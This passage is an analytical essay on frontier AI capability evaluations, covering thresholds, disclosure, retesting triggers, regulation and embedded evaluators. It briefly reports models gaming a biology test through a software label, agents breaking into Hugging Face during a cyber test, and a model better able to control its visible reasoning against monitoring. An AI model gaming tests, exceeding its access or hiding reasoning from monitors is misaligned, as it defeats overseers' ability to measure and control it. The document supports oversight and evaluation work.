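OpenAI's biology results show how much difference this makes. Astra stayed below the Critical threshold on all four of the current tests. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 at predicting how well altered viruses package genetic material, and 0.45 against 0.75 at predicting which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells. The first score is close to the threshold, but GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 0.529, so there was no sign of progress. OpenAI acknowledges that most of these thresholds were difficult to set. It relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and other experts might choose different thresholds,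 which they can apply to the scores themselves.

Details about the tests are useful too. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because some unfinished versions of its models had used a label in the test software, "single_true", to work out how many right answers each question had. Knowing this, readers can treat the test's earlier results more cautiously.

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information. OpenAI has not named the browser or operating system that Astra broke into, because their makers may not have fixed the flaws yet. Published questions can also end up in training data. But a developer can usually publish the score, the number of questions and the margin of error without giving away the test. thezvi complains in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro mentioned many tests without giving the results, and that Anthropic's much longer report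 sometimes did the same.

Scores also need context, because a 47 from a team that had two days with a heavily restricted model means something different from a 47 after two months with full access. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 evaluation reports on how well they explained their methods and circumstances, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86. The lowest averages were 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and 0.35 for what access and resources they had. The reports date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones may do better.

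### What should trigger a new test

Staufer and colleagues also recommend that evaluators state when they will repeat a test and what would make its result out of date, such as substantial further training or a new kind of use. Developers have scheduled new tests based on elapsed time, added computing power and release.

The early policies based their testing schedules largely on computing power. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts computing power for better algorithms, and at least every three months. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, used a twofold increase. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase or three months of progress in fine-tuning. If a training run grows to 16 times the effective compute of the last tested model, a twofold trigger requires four tests, a fourfold trigger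 two and a sixfold trigger one.

A computing trigger adjusts to the pace of development, so a developer that trains nothing new doesn't have to repeat its tests. But it can miss a model that improves because someone gives it better tools or lets it work for longer. A time trigger would eventually catch such changes, though possibly months late. Testing at release covers the version that customers will use, but it comes too late to prevent harm during development. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test in July 2026, and a rule to test at release would not have prompted a check beforehand.

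Current policies combine these triggers. OpenAI's Critical level applies during development, and the company made its first announcement about Astra almost four weeks before release. Anthropic publishes a system card for each new model and regular Risk Reports on its models as a group. If a new model is "significantly more capable", the company must also discuss how the model affects the previous Risk Report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a section on unreleased models. It also lists recent policy changes, including new thresholds for AI research and for new weapons, and new rules on the dates each report covers.

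State laws add minimum schedules. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, but developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's approach.

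The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for them to define points during development at which they will run lighter tests, and to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for models that haven't changed. It also generally calls for independent outside evaluators. Of these texts, the Code comes closest to combining all three triggers.

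### How much changes between audits

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a rough idea of how quickly a test result ages. If the horizon doubles every D months, then after m months it has grown by a factor of

2^(m/D).

| Time between audits | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
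| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a model that handles ten-hour tasks at one yearly audit would have successors that handle 80-hour tasks by the next. At a randomly chosen moment, the latest audit is on average six months old, so the typical gap is closer to threefold. If testing and publication take two months, the gap widens by another 41% before the results are published.

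Dangerous abilities don't all grow at this rate. Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored the same on predicting how altered viruses package genetic material. A developer that used one testing interval for every danger would therefore test some abilities too late and others more often than necessary. It could instead run a short, inexpensive set of tests on each new version and do the full assessment in an area only when those scores change noticeably. The short tests would need regular replacement, because a test can't show further improvement once models score near its maximum.

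A yearly audit is easier to defend if it examines procedures instead of models. An auditor might check whether the company ran the tests it promised, who could overrule a safety decision, or how well the company protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). These findings don't necessarily go out of date when the models improve. A sound rule for pausing unsafe work, for example, can apply to a model that didn't exist when the auditor visited.

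Procedures can still change quickly. OpenAI rebuilt much of its isolation and monitoring in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February to at least version 3.3 later in 2026, with a reworded threshold for new weapons. A procedure can also become less effective as models improve, even if nobody changes it. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so monitoring that reasoning may provide less protection than it did with the older model. A yearly audit of procedures would work better if a major policy change, a serious incident or a new danger level brought the next audit forward.

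### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators often have little time with a model before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but couldn't complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps. The institute reported that the short testing period had limited the depth of its analysis. Two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

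In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not others followed, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators who work inside a company could test a model while it is still in training, instead of waiting for a release or a yearly audit. They could also investigate surprising results while the people who ran the test still remember how they did it.

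How much this adds will depend on the evaluator's access and independence. An evaluator who can see only finished reports would learn little more than an outside reader, while one who can choose the model version, run new tests and read the transcripts could check a claim such as "not CB-2" directly. Evaluators who depend on the company for pay and access also have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, like the auditors in Gujarat who were hired by the polluting plants they audited. A fixed term, payment from a common fund and the right to publish without the company's approval would reduce that pressure.
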